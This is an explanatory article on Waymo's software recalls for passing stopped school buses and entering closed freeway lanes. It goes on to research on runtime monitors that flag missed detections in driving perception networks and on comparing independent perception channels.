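Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November that software updates were in place to solve the problem. The district counted five more violations after that letter. On 20 November it demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when school buses run, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports. Waymo refused. The five violations are weak evidence that the repair failed, because Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November and some of the cars involved may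 still have had the old version.

### A fault that came with an update

Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and filed it five days later. A recall is the formal US procedure for correcting a safety defect. The cars did not have to go to a workshop for this one because they had already received the new software. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo considered the repair sufficient and again declined to suspend service around schools.

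In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the school bus failures to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The affected cars stopped or slowed down for the bus, but some then set off again while its signals were still on. Waymo's software had long included features that keep a car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. These caused no such trouble until the release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new method, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the school bus's way, and the car drove past the bus to clear the road.

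The filing therefore attributes the error to prediction and planning rather than to the detector, since the cars were already responding to the bus when it occurred. Because Waymo could trace the error to a specific conflict between two parts of the software, it should be easier to repair than a weakness in a trained detector.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and found the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix before the next regular software update. The fix, which stops the car from prioritizing keeping out of the way over waiting for the bus, reached all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

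The Austin district alone had counted more violations than that. Some may have had a different cause or may not have led to a citation. Waymo named no cities in its filing, so the filing does not show whether the same fault caused the Atlanta incident.

### The bus on East Oltorf Street

On the morning of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the repair, an empty Waymo car in Austin came towards a school bus that was picking up students. The bus was flashing its red lights and had both stop arms out. The weather was clear and the road had no median. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account, based on video.

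The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise driverless cars from a distance. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

The November repair could not have prevented this, because it addressed a different cause of the same failure. It dealt with cars setting off to get out of a bus's way, but this car set off because a person gave it a wrong answer. Perception may have contributed, since uncertainty about the signals led the software to request help, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The design also allowed one mistaken reply to release a car that had already stopped correctly.

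The district reported another violation two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Its total rose from 20 at the start of December to 24 by mid-January, a period of about six weeks that included two weeks of school holidays. The district had earlier calculated an average of 1.5 violations a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. At that rate, four weeks of school would produce about six violations on average, and four or fewer would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The Austin figures up to January are therefore too small to show whether the repair helped.

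### What the recall query says

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened recall query RQ26006 to examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the incidents after it. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. NHTSA wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA keeps the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

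A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed. Nor does the word "majority" show whether the repair reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, whereas the query opened almost a year after it, with roughly nine months of school in between. In a hypothetical case with 20 incidents in the two months before the repair and 30 in the nine months after, 60% would have happened after the repair, even though the monthly rate fell by two thirds, from 10 to 3.3. If 90 had happened after the repair, they would also be a majority, but the rate would not have fallen at all.

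It does show that the repair did not end the problem, and Waymo does not say that it did. The company says it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March. Both statements could be true if most of the later incidents happened during the first winter. If so, further changes after the recall may have helped more than the original repair. But a citation requires a camera or police officer to record the violation and someone to issue the ticket, and schools were closed for part of the time since March. St-Pierre reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) that Waymo also wants to keep discussing how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

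### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's difficulties with closed lanes began in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past signs for planned ramp closures and into freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures.

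On 18 May, despite those measures, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. It began installing new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other freeway hazards and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

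Closed-lane incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the recall documents that Waymo cars were involved in eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Around the same time, another Waymo tried to overtake California Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic in all lanes with a rolling roadblock. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too.

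The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, then barred Waymo from California freeways. The department called Waymo cars' repeated entries into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the zones contain workers and equipment. Waymo soon stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country.

In the third week of November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways while it works on the software. The other covers cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had already updated the software for that. The Machine Record, a public register of incidents with commercial robots, reports that Waymo calls the recalls a standard part of its approach to safety and says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

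Press reports differ on the size of the November recalls. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for each, the whole fleet with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, while a report listed in The Machine Record gives 3,871. The lower figure appears in Waymo's June filing, which covered only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway trips. It was probably carried over by mistake, so 4,488 is the better figure for November.

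It is hard to tell whether the June repair reduced the risk. The June filing lists 13 entries into closed zones in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the November documents report 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The totals are similar, but Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the spring and may have driven far more freeway miles in the autumn, so the rate per mile could have fallen substantially, though not enough to satisfy California.

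### Which part of the system failed

Only some of these incidents began with perception. The table gives the causes that Waymo's filings and the NTSB's preliminary account describe.

| Incidents | Perception | Prediction and planning | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, September to November 2025 | Not blamed | Software calculated that the car was in the bus's way | Not mentioned |
| School bus in Austin, 12 January 2026 | Software was unsure whether the signals were active | Car drove on after the reply | Agent wrongly answered "No" |
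| Phoenix freeways, April 2026 | Cars did not recognise ramp closure signs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Bay Area freeways, May 2026 | Cars may not have recognised the construction zone | Avoiding other hazards may have taken priority | Not mentioned |

Waymo joins its two explanations for the Bay Area cases with "and/or", so outsiders cannot tell how many of the seven cars failed to recognise the zone and how many recognised it but drove in to avoid something else. This matters for the repair because a car that does not recognise a closed lane needs better perception, and giving closed lanes a higher priority will not help it.

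No cause is public for the other school bus incidents after the repair, and NHTSA opened its query partly to find one. Waymo's announcement of the November closed-lane recall refers only to unusual circumstances. The company's announcement also leaves unclear whether the cars failed to recognise police hand signals or recognised them and responded wrongly.

### Why the next case can escape the repair

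Engineers repair a failure using the examples they have, and they have few examples of rare situations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the school bus fault. A car can meet a bus from behind, from the front or from a side street on either side. The signals can be off, flashing without the stop arm, or flashing with it. If there are four possible road layouts, that makes 48 combinations, not counting rain, low sun or a van that hides the stop arm. The Atlanta car approached the bus from the side, and the car on East Oltorf Street approached from the front across several lanes.

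Testing the repair also takes many examples. A developer needs about 300 encounters without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the car fails in fewer than one in 100, by the same formula that gives the test mileage for fatal crashes. A fleet of thousands can quickly collect 300 encounters with school buses, but collecting 300 for each combination takes much longer. An average over all encounters can hide one combination in which the car nearly always fails. Engineers can stage the missing combinations, but only the ones they think of.

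Closed lanes vary even more. In Phoenix the cars had to recognize a closure from a sign at a ramp, and in the Bay Area from a row of cones with gaps wide enough to drive through. A rolling roadblock can be just a police car moving across the lanes, without cones or signs. A human driver understands that all of these mean the road ahead is closed, but a network trained on one may not have learned anything useful for recognizing the others.

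Some of the June improvements also depended on the ability that had failed. The car slows down and responds better to emergency vehicles when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so a car that detects no sign of the zone gets neither benefit. A low threshold for "may be" helps by letting the car slow down on weak evidence, but it also makes the car slow down more often for cones left on the shoulder. Advance information about planned closures does not depend on the car's sensors, but it covers only closures that someone has reported.

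A repair can also change behaviour that used to be right, which is how the school bus fault arose. Engineers changed the prediction method in August 2025, and a feature that had worked until then began to send cars past stopped buses. Each correction for school buses and closed lanes also makes one mistake less likely and another more likely. A car that never moves for a priority vehicle may block an ambulance, and one that gives more weight to cones may give too little to the hazard it was avoiding.

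Developers guard against this with regression tests, which run the new software through situations that the old version handled correctly. These tests find a new fault only if they include a situation that activates it, and the tests of the August release evidently did not. Waymo validated the school bus repair before installing it.

### What repairing a whole fleet achieves

Waymo's repair still compares well with the ways of correcting human drivers. Six vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, and five of them were ordinary passenger vehicles. Fines and campaigns may persuade some of those drivers to stop next time, but nobody can correct every driver in a city within weeks. Waymo installed its correction in every affected car within eight weeks of the first known case. New cars then start with the corrected software, so the correction doesn't have to be repeated as it does for new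 human drivers.

Repairs can therefore lower the incident rate permanently, even if they never bring it to zero. Most people would accept a car that passes one stopped bus in 10,000 if human drivers pass one in 100. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the filing gives neither Waymo's rate nor the human rate, so the public cannot compare them. Waymo says its rate of serious crashes is 95% below that of human drivers, but this does not show how often its cars pass stopped buses, because a car can break the school bus law many times before a child is in its path.

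Waymo adds in its filing that the cars' pedestrian-detection sensors kept working as they drove past the buses. This lowers the risk and may be part of the reason nobody was hurt. But when a car doesn't stop, a child's safety depends on the car detecting the child in time, which is especially difficult because the bus hides a child crossing in front of it until the last moment. The law requires drivers to stop so that they do not have to see the child in time.

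When cars run identical software, an update can spread a fault as quickly as a fix. The August release put the school bus fault in about 3,000 vehicles, and seven cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the same region on a single day. Cars that run the same network tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so the first failure is a warning about every car behind it. If a person or an automated system notices that failure, the company could close the road to the rest of its fleet within minutes, long before it has repaired the software.

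## Monitors that read a detector's internal signals

A company can close a road to the rest of its fleet after the first failure only if it knows about that failure. When a detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box, score or error message for that person. Engineers try to catch such failures with runtime monitors, which run beside the detector and raise an alarm when its output is probably wrong. Many of these monitors read the detector's intermediate results, which may still contain traces of an object missing from the final output.

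### How a detector loses an object

In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced missed objects through two common camera detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Both start from candidate boxes. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Faster R-CNN selects 1,000 regions that might contain an object, while RetinaNet checks all 163,206 boxes on a fixed grid. A classifier scores each candidate for every kind of object and for "background". The detector discards candidates whose object scores are all below a threshold and keeps the highest-scoring box where several overlap.

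On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the two detectors missed 29% and 33% of the labelled objects. In about 58% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 78% of RetinaNet's, a candidate box had surrounded the object correctly, but the classifier scored the box as background. The detector discards such a box along with hundreds or thousands that contain only background, so its output gives no sign of the miss.

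The detector therefore often has some information about an object it misses. Miller and colleagues suggest using the regions that Faster R-CNN selects early on, since a promising region without a final box may mean a missed object. But Faster R-CNN selects 1,000 regions in every image, and most of them contain no object.

### Why the detector's confidence is a poor alarm

The simplest monitor, which raises an alarm when the detector's scores are low, can fail to flag a missed pedestrian. Each score belongs to a box, and the detector draws no box around a pedestrian it misses. The monitor can use only the scores of other objects in the scene, which may be high because the parked cars around her are easy to detect.

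Yatbaz and colleagues tested this idea on CenterPoint, the lidar detector whose misses they had counted. They took the highest score in each frame and treated a low value as a warning. They measured the monitor's performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen frame with a missed road user as more suspicious than a randomly chosen frame without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1.

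CenterPoint's confidence reached 0.436, which is worse than guessing, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and the highest confidence score in a frame tends to rise with the number of objects. Treating a high score as the warning instead would give 0.564, still not much better than guessing.

Calibrating the scores would not help, since an object without a box has no score to correct. An earlier survey by Yatbaz and colleagues also describes running several networks and comparing their outputs, which can reveal a missing box if one network draws it and another does not.

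A detector can also give a wrong label a high score. In a test described in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor caught 29 of 31 silent failures in 100 difficult scenes. In both failures it missed, the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. With only 31 failures in the test, the monitor's true detection rate could be below 80%.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

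*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes monitors that check a network's input, internal activations or output. An input monitor might try to reconstruct each image with a network trained on normal ones, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of something unusual. An output monitor might check for labels that keep changing, as they did for Elaine Herzberg. The survey concludes that no single monitor covers every risk. Input monitors find obvious anomalies but are less reliable for subtle ones, and the network's overconfidence makes output monitors less reliable. Internal monitors can reveal more but often need a lot of computing power.

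Monitors also differ in what they are designed to recognise. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions: whether conditions are within the operational design domain, whether an image differs from the training data, and whether the network is likely to be wrong about the image. Much of the research addresses the second question and is called "out-of-distribution detection". Developers can build an out-of-distribution monitor without collecting examples of failure.

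Even a monitor that perfectly separated familiar from unfamiliar images would miss many of a network's errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated a monitor that rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. They tested it on 27 combinations of image collections, with two classification networks. When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object the network had never learned, the monitor typically still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were merely brighter, blurred or altered by an attacker.

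Such a monitor also rejects correct answers. One of the networks classified 94% of ordinary test images correctly and still got 80% right after the researchers brightened them. Rejecting all the brightened images would throw away four correct answers for every wrong one.

Novelty is an even weaker predictor of missed people in ordinary scenes. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) adapted three novelty monitors to a camera detector and tested whether they could identify the COCO photographs in which the detector had missed a person. The monitors scored an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.55, little better than guessing.

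### The neuron-pattern monitor of 2018

An early monitor of internal activations already involved a trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) treated each neuron as off or on, since many artificial neurons output either zero or a positive number. After training a network to classify images, they ran the training images through it again. For each class, they stored the on-off patterns that one late layer produced for correctly classified images. During operation, the monitor warns if the current pattern is not among those stored.

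That rule gives many needless warnings, so the researchers also accepted patterns that differ from a stored one in a few neurons. They tried this on handwritten digits, with a network that misclassified 1.19% of images. Their published rates imply these results for every 10,000 images, of which the network gets 119 wrong:

| Neurons that may differ | Warnings | Errors caught | Share of warnings that are right |
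|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 11% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 22% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 32% |

Allowing two neurons to differ made the warnings three times as reliable but cut the share of errors the monitor caught from 69% to 16%.

A warning from this monitor guarantees that the store contains no similar pattern. Cheng and colleagues argue that this guarantee makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical one. But an unseen pattern may still lead to a correct answer, as most did here. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) later compared several monitors based on training data and found that their overall accuracy tended to be as bad as random guessing. They raised too many false alarms in some scenarios and missed too many errors in others.

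All of these monitors were applied to classifiers, which output one label for every image. A detector is harder to monitor because it outputs nothing for a pedestrian it misses, so there is no prediction to check.

### How TRIM works

TRIM, which Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati published in October 2026, looks for missed objects without changing or retraining the detector. It works in three steps:

1. While CenterPoint processes a lidar frame, TRIM copies intermediate results from three points in the network, which have 128, 256 and 256 channels. Each channel is a grid over the car's surroundings, and the number in each cell shows how strongly one learned feature appears there.
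2. For every channel, TRIM calculates five statistics over the whole grid: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. That gives 5 × (128 + 256 + 256) = 3,200 numbers per frame.
3. A small temporal convolutional network, which applies learned weights along a sequence, takes the summaries of the current frame and the three before it. It outputs the probability that CenterPoint is missing something in the current frame.

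The monitor learns from frames in which people have labelled every road user. As in the count of CenterPoint's misses, a frame counts as an error if any road user in the corridor ahead has no matching box nearby. The frames come from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 20-second driving scenes with two labelled frames per second. The researchers trained the monitor on 560 scenes, used another 140 to choose its settings, and tested it on 150 more.

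The best version of the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.686 with single frames and 0.704 with four frames. It used only the two earlier points in the network, or 1,920 numbers. Adding the third point lowered the scores slightly, to 0.679 and 0.692.

So the activations contain a usable signal, but tracking them over time adds little. Out of 100 pairs of frames, each with one frame that contains a miss and one that doesn't, the temporal version ranks about two more pairs correctly. The AUROC on the scenes used to choose the settings was 0.736, so changing the scenes made more difference than adding temporal context. The single-frame and temporal versions were tested on the same scenes, which makes the comparison fairer, but 150 short scenes are a small sample.

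The statistics also discard all information about location. A distant pedestrian affects only a few cells in a grid of thousands, so it hardly changes a channel's mean. TRIM therefore probably recognises the kinds of scene in which CenterPoint tends to miss things, rather than individual misses. When Yatbaz and colleagues trained the full version to predict errors half a second ahead, it did as well as on the current frame, which fits this explanation. The result could also mean that misses often last longer than half a second, and that the monitor is recognising ones that have already begun.

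TRIM at least runs quickly. Calculating the statistics takes under a millisecond on a powerful graphics card, and the temporal network takes about 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

### What an alarm is worth

An AUROC of 0.704 is a poor guide to how the monitor would perform in a car, where it needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A lower threshold catches more misses but causes more false alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues report the false-alarm rate at several levels of recall, the share of frames with a miss that the monitor flags.

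Out of 1,000 test frames, about 153 contain a miss and 847 do not. At 95% recall, the best version of TRIM flags about 145 of the 153. It also flags 75.9% of the other 847, which adds about 643 false alarms. Of its 788 alarms, 18% are correct.

| Recall | Frames with a miss flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76 | 202 | 27% |
| 80% | 122 | 425 | 22% |
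| 90% | 137 | 544 | 20% |
| 95% | 145 | 643 | 18% |

At two frames a second, 1,000 frames last a little over eight minutes. No car could brake or hand over control 788 times in that period. An alarm also adds little information, since 15% of all frames contain a miss anyway. The absence of an alarm is more informative. At 95% recall, about 212 frames raise no alarm, and only 8 of them, under 4%, contain a miss. A car could in principle drive normally when there is no alarm and more cautiously when there is one, but it would then drive cautiously for nearly four fifths of the trip.

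Even a much better monitor would be a nuisance if the car braked at every alarm. With the same recall and a false-alarm rate of 5%, more than three quarters of its alarms would be correct, but it would still raise 42 false ones in eight minutes, or one every 12 seconds.

These figures also do not measure how many dangerous misses TRIM catches. The label counts any missed road user in a corridor 11 m wide, including a parked car or a truck in the next lane, so many of the correct alarms would be for harmless misses.

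The label also leaves out some dangerous misses. A pedestrian standing just outside the corridor, 5.5 m to the side, needs about three seconds at walking pace to reach the car's path. At 50 km/h the car covers about 45 m in that time, so it could hit a pedestrian who is missing from its map, even though the label doesn't count that miss as an error.

The alarm also does not indicate which object is missing or where it is. The car can slow down or increase its distance from other vehicles, but it cannot steer around an object it has not located. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as an additional signal for a larger safety system, not as an alarm to use alone.

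### Other ways to read the signals

Three other monitors take different approaches to the same task, and all of them watch camera detectors.

Activation shaping simplifies the activations before a monitor reads them. In *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) took the activations from the last layer of the detector's feature extractor and set the lowest 75% or 90% of the values to zero. They then trained a second image network to recognise bad frames from the remaining values. With two research detectors, a far simpler summary that used only the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel, much like TRIM's statistics, did about as well by AUROC.

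Keser and Knoll's Layer Feature Attention (*LFA*, June 2026) averages each channel at four stages of the detector and trains a small network to set each stage's weight. With Faster R-CNN on one dataset, this raised AUROC to 0.842, from 0.793 for a monitor that used only the last stage. Weighting all four stages equally gave 0.820, so about half of the gain came from using more stages.

Knowledge-guided failure prediction (Zimmermann and colleagues, March 2026) compares the features of YOLOv8, a widely used detector, with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from images without labels. The monitor condenses each network's features into 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two resulting vectors. It learned from about 58,000 photographs to make the angle small when YOLOv8 had found every person and large when it had missed one.

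At a false-alarm rate of 5%, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. The monitor raised this figure by setting aside images on which YOLOv8 did badly, not by improving the detector. Part of the monitor's success may come from recognising crowds, since images of crowds are more likely to contain a miss. But that cannot be the main explanation, because a classifier that used only DINO's features, which should also reveal a crowd, raised the figure to just 69.1%.

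This is the most impressive of the four results, but it comes from photographs, not driving. The monitor also has to run a second large network on each image, and the researchers have not yet measured the delay this causes.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The published scores invite a ranking in which TRIM comes last.

| Monitor | Dataset | What counts as an error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
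| TRIM | nuScenes | Any missed road user in the corridor ahead | 0.70 |
| Layer Feature Attention | KITTI | Any missed vehicle or person in the image | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Layer Feature Attention | BDD100K | Any missed vehicle or person in the image | 0.72 to 0.80 |
| Activation shaping | KITTI | A poor average score for the image | 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Activation shaping | BDD100K | A poor average score for the image | 0.77 to 0.82 |
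| Knowledge-guided | COCO | Any missed person in the image | 0.93 |

Changing only the definition of an error can reverse such a ranking. In the activation-shaping study, a frame counted as an error if its mean average precision was below 0.5. This measure combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its boxes are right, averaged over the classes. Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor for YOLOv8 reached an AUROC of 0.95 on KITTI when they set the limit at 0.4, but only 0.64 when they set it at 0.7. Frames on which a detector fails badly are easier to recognise than frames with one small mistake.

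The average can also hide a serious mistake. One frame shown in the paper counted as correct even though the detector had missed a cyclist, because it had found enough of the other objects.

The datasets differ too. KITTI contains 7,481 labelled camera images from in and around one German city, Karlsruhe, while BDD100K covers several parts of the United States in varied weather and light. TRIM used the lidar data in nuScenes, where a distant pedestrian may appear as only a few points. The nuScenes split also keeps each scene within a single set. Both camera studies split KITTI by image, which made the test too easy if similar images from one drive ended up in both the training and test sets.

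Results can change even when the dataset and the type of detector stay the same. Keser and Knoll re-ran activation shaping with Faster R-CNN and got 0.77 on KITTI and 0.70 on BDD100K, compared with 0.83 and 0.77 in the original study. They had changed the definition of an error and the way the monitor processed the activations.

It is also unclear what one baseline in their comparison used. They describe this baseline, which reached 0.70 to 0.85, as using only the detector's confidence scores, but the work they cite for it uses statistics of the activations. If the baseline did use confidence, then confidence works far better for their camera detectors than it did for CenterPoint.

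A fair comparison would run all four monitors on the same detector and the same drives, and label the misses that could lead to a crash. It would also have to report false alarms, which neither camera study of driving images does directly. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for this purpose: how much safer the monitor makes the system, how much danger remains, and how much useful operation is lost because of the monitor. A monitor that kept the car safe by stopping it all the time would score very badly on the third measure.

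### A learned monitor can fail too

If training cannot prepare a detector for every scene, the same is true of a monitor. A learned monitor needs examples of the detector's misses, and it may not recognise a kind of miss that those examples do not include. TRIM and Layer Feature Attention also depend on the features of the network they check. If an unusual vehicle hardly affects those features, the monitor has as little information about it as the detector does.

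The best evidence for this objection comes from the 2024 study, in which Yatbaz and colleagues trained monitors on KITTI and tested them on BDD100K, and vice versa. The AUROC of activation shaping fell from 0.77–0.92 to 0.43–0.64, so in several cases it was no better than guessing. After the switch, some monitors flagged almost every frame while others flagged almost none, and one missed 99.9% of the errors. A monitor that stops raising alarms in unfamiliar surroundings is worse than no monitor if the rest of the system assumes that no alarm means the detector is working.

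Zimmermann and colleagues designed their monitor to avoid this. Two random directions in a space of 64 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so if either network produces meaningless features for an unfamiliar image, the angle should be large and the monitor should reject the image. Their tests on unusual kinds of image only partly support this. The AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.80, and YOLOv8 found only 19% of the people in the cartoons that the monitor accepted. In their conclusion, they nevertheless claim about 85% for unfamiliar images as well, although their results average 34%. In rain, snow and fog, which matter more for driving than cartoons do, the gain was modest, from 66% to 71%.

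A learned monitor can still be useful even though, as the objection shows, it cannot guarantee safety. It has an easier task than the detector because it only has to judge whether something is probably wrong, and doesn't have to locate the error. Even an unreliable monitor can help, as long as responding to an alarm causes little disruption.

One such use is choosing which recordings people should label. At 50% recall, 27% of the frames that TRIM flags contain a miss, compared with 15% of frames chosen at random, so a developer who labels the flagged frames finds nearly twice as many misses for the same effort. A false alarm takes only a few minutes of somebody's time. Cheng and colleagues had a related use in mind. If a car keeps producing patterns that are not in the store, its surroundings have probably changed and the network may need an update.

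A weak alarm can also strengthen other evidence. At the same setting, TRIM is about twice as likely to flag a frame with a miss as a frame without one. If a second monitor is equally good and its mistakes are independent of TRIM's, the chance of a miss rises to about 44% when both raise an alarm. That might justify slowing slightly, but hardly an emergency stop. If crowded streets tend to trigger both monitors, the second alarm adds much less evidence of a miss.

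### What independence would require

A monitor is independent if it still works in the cases where the detector fails, and separate hardware or software is not enough to ensure that. TRIM takes its numbers from inside CenterPoint, so it is about as dependent on the detector as a monitor can be. The knowledge-guided monitor adds a network with different training, but both networks receive the same image, so neither can find a pedestrian that glare has washed out.

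A monitor's effectiveness can depend on the system it checks, even when the monitor has its own sensor. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) describes a simulated car with a neural network that drove and a separate monitor that used lidar to detect imminent collisions. The researchers recorded drives by successive versions of the network, then replayed them with the monitor on and counted how many crashes it prevented. As the network learned to drive better, the monitor could become less effective. Some additional training made the network safer by itself but made the network and monitor together less safe.

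For example, suppose a detector has 100 dangerous misses over some distance and a monitor catches 80 of them, so its coverage is 80% and 20 misses go uncaught. Retraining then removes 50 misses, all of a kind that the monitor was catching. The detector now has half as many dangerous misses, but the monitor catches only 30 of the remaining 50, or 60%, and the same 20 go uncaught. If the retraining also introduces five new misses that the monitor cannot recognise, 25 go uncaught, and the car is more dangerous than before.

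A developer therefore has to measure a monitor's coverage again whenever the detector changes. If the monitor reads activations, the developer also has to retrain it, because retraining the detector changes what the activations mean. This requires examples of the new detector's misses, which become rarer as the detector improves.

A more independent monitor would use a different sensor, method and training data from the detector, and its developers would measure how often the two fail together. Such a monitor could compare two sensors and warn when they disagree, for example when radar registers something solid where the camera's detector finds empty road. This comparison could catch a miss even if no one had collected examples of that kind.

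## Comparing independent perception channels on the road

A perception channel is a complete path from a sensor to a list of objects. If a car has one channel built on cameras and another built on lidar, a monitor can compare their lists during the drive and raise an alarm when they differ. This alarm includes the position of the object that triggered it, unlike an alarm from a monitor that reads a detector's activations.

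Most automated cars carry several kinds of sensor, but they usually merge the data into a single description of the road. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calls this arrangement redundant but not independent, because mud on the camera lens can spoil the only description the car has. Fu and colleagues describe Mobileye's True Redundancy system, which instead has two channels that build separate descriptions, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. The drawback is cost, and Yatbaz and colleagues note that extra sensors used only for monitoring are not always worth the money in production cars.

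### Why test drivers took over

A second channel helps most if the first usually fails without anything being broken. Fu and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker NXP and two Dutch research institutions, based their five-to-one ratio of insufficiencies to faults on more than 2,500 disengagements that companies reported to California for 2021. A disengagement is the end of automated driving during a trip, usually because the driver takes over. They counted a fault only where the report clearly stated one, and excluded cases where the system correctly switched itself off without creating a hazard. They could use over 90% of the data.

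The ratio is rough. Companies explain their disengagements in very different detail, so some unreported software bugs may have been counted as insufficiencies. The insufficiencies also include errors in planning and prediction. The data are five years old and describe takeovers, not crashes. Still, the two causes would be equally common only if two of every five disengagements attributed to insufficiencies were actually caused by faults.

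The researchers also watched 32 videos of road tests, just over ten hours of footage, and compared the street with what the car's display showed. They found 71 situations in which the system got something wrong. In 62 of them, a collision or another hazard could have followed if the driver had not stepped in or other road users had behaved differently. The car did not warn of an internal fault in any of these situations. Companies published some of the videos and may have picked their better drives.

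### Three driving systems and one cyclist

If driving systems have different weaknesses, one may work when another fails. Fu and colleagues tested this with Apollo and two other publicly available systems, Autoware.Auto and openpilot. A script drove a simulated car through a junction in clear weather, and the researchers repeated exactly the same traffic for each system. None of the three controlled the car, so a mistake by one could not change the scene for the others.

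The systems made 42 errors across 11 scenarios, and 23 of these were missed objects. Openpilot missed 17, Autoware 4 and Apollo 2. These counts are weak evidence of which system is best, because this version of Autoware was made for parking and openpilot for highways.

In one scenario, a cyclist rode quickly across the car's path. Apollo, the most capable of the three systems, detected the bicycle only after it had crossed, while Autoware tracked it from the moment it reached the junction. Both systems relied on lidar for detection in this set-up, so the difference probably came from the software. Apollo uses neural networks, whereas Autoware groups neighbouring lidar points into objects by their distance from one another. A simpler channel can therefore make up for a failure in a more capable one, but 11 scenarios at one junction are too few to show how often this happens.

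### Choosing a channel without a vote

A majority vote can settle a disagreement among three copies of the same computer, because they should all give the same answer and one that differs must be broken. This reasoning doesn't hold for three channels with different sensors and software, which can disagree even when all of them are right. For example, one channel may plan to pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right. Both plans are safe, but averaging them would steer the car into the obstacle.

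The majority can also be wrong. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a child is crossing the street and two of three channels detect the child. One of those two still plans to drive on, as does the channel that missed the child. A vote on the plans would come out two to one for driving on, towards the child.

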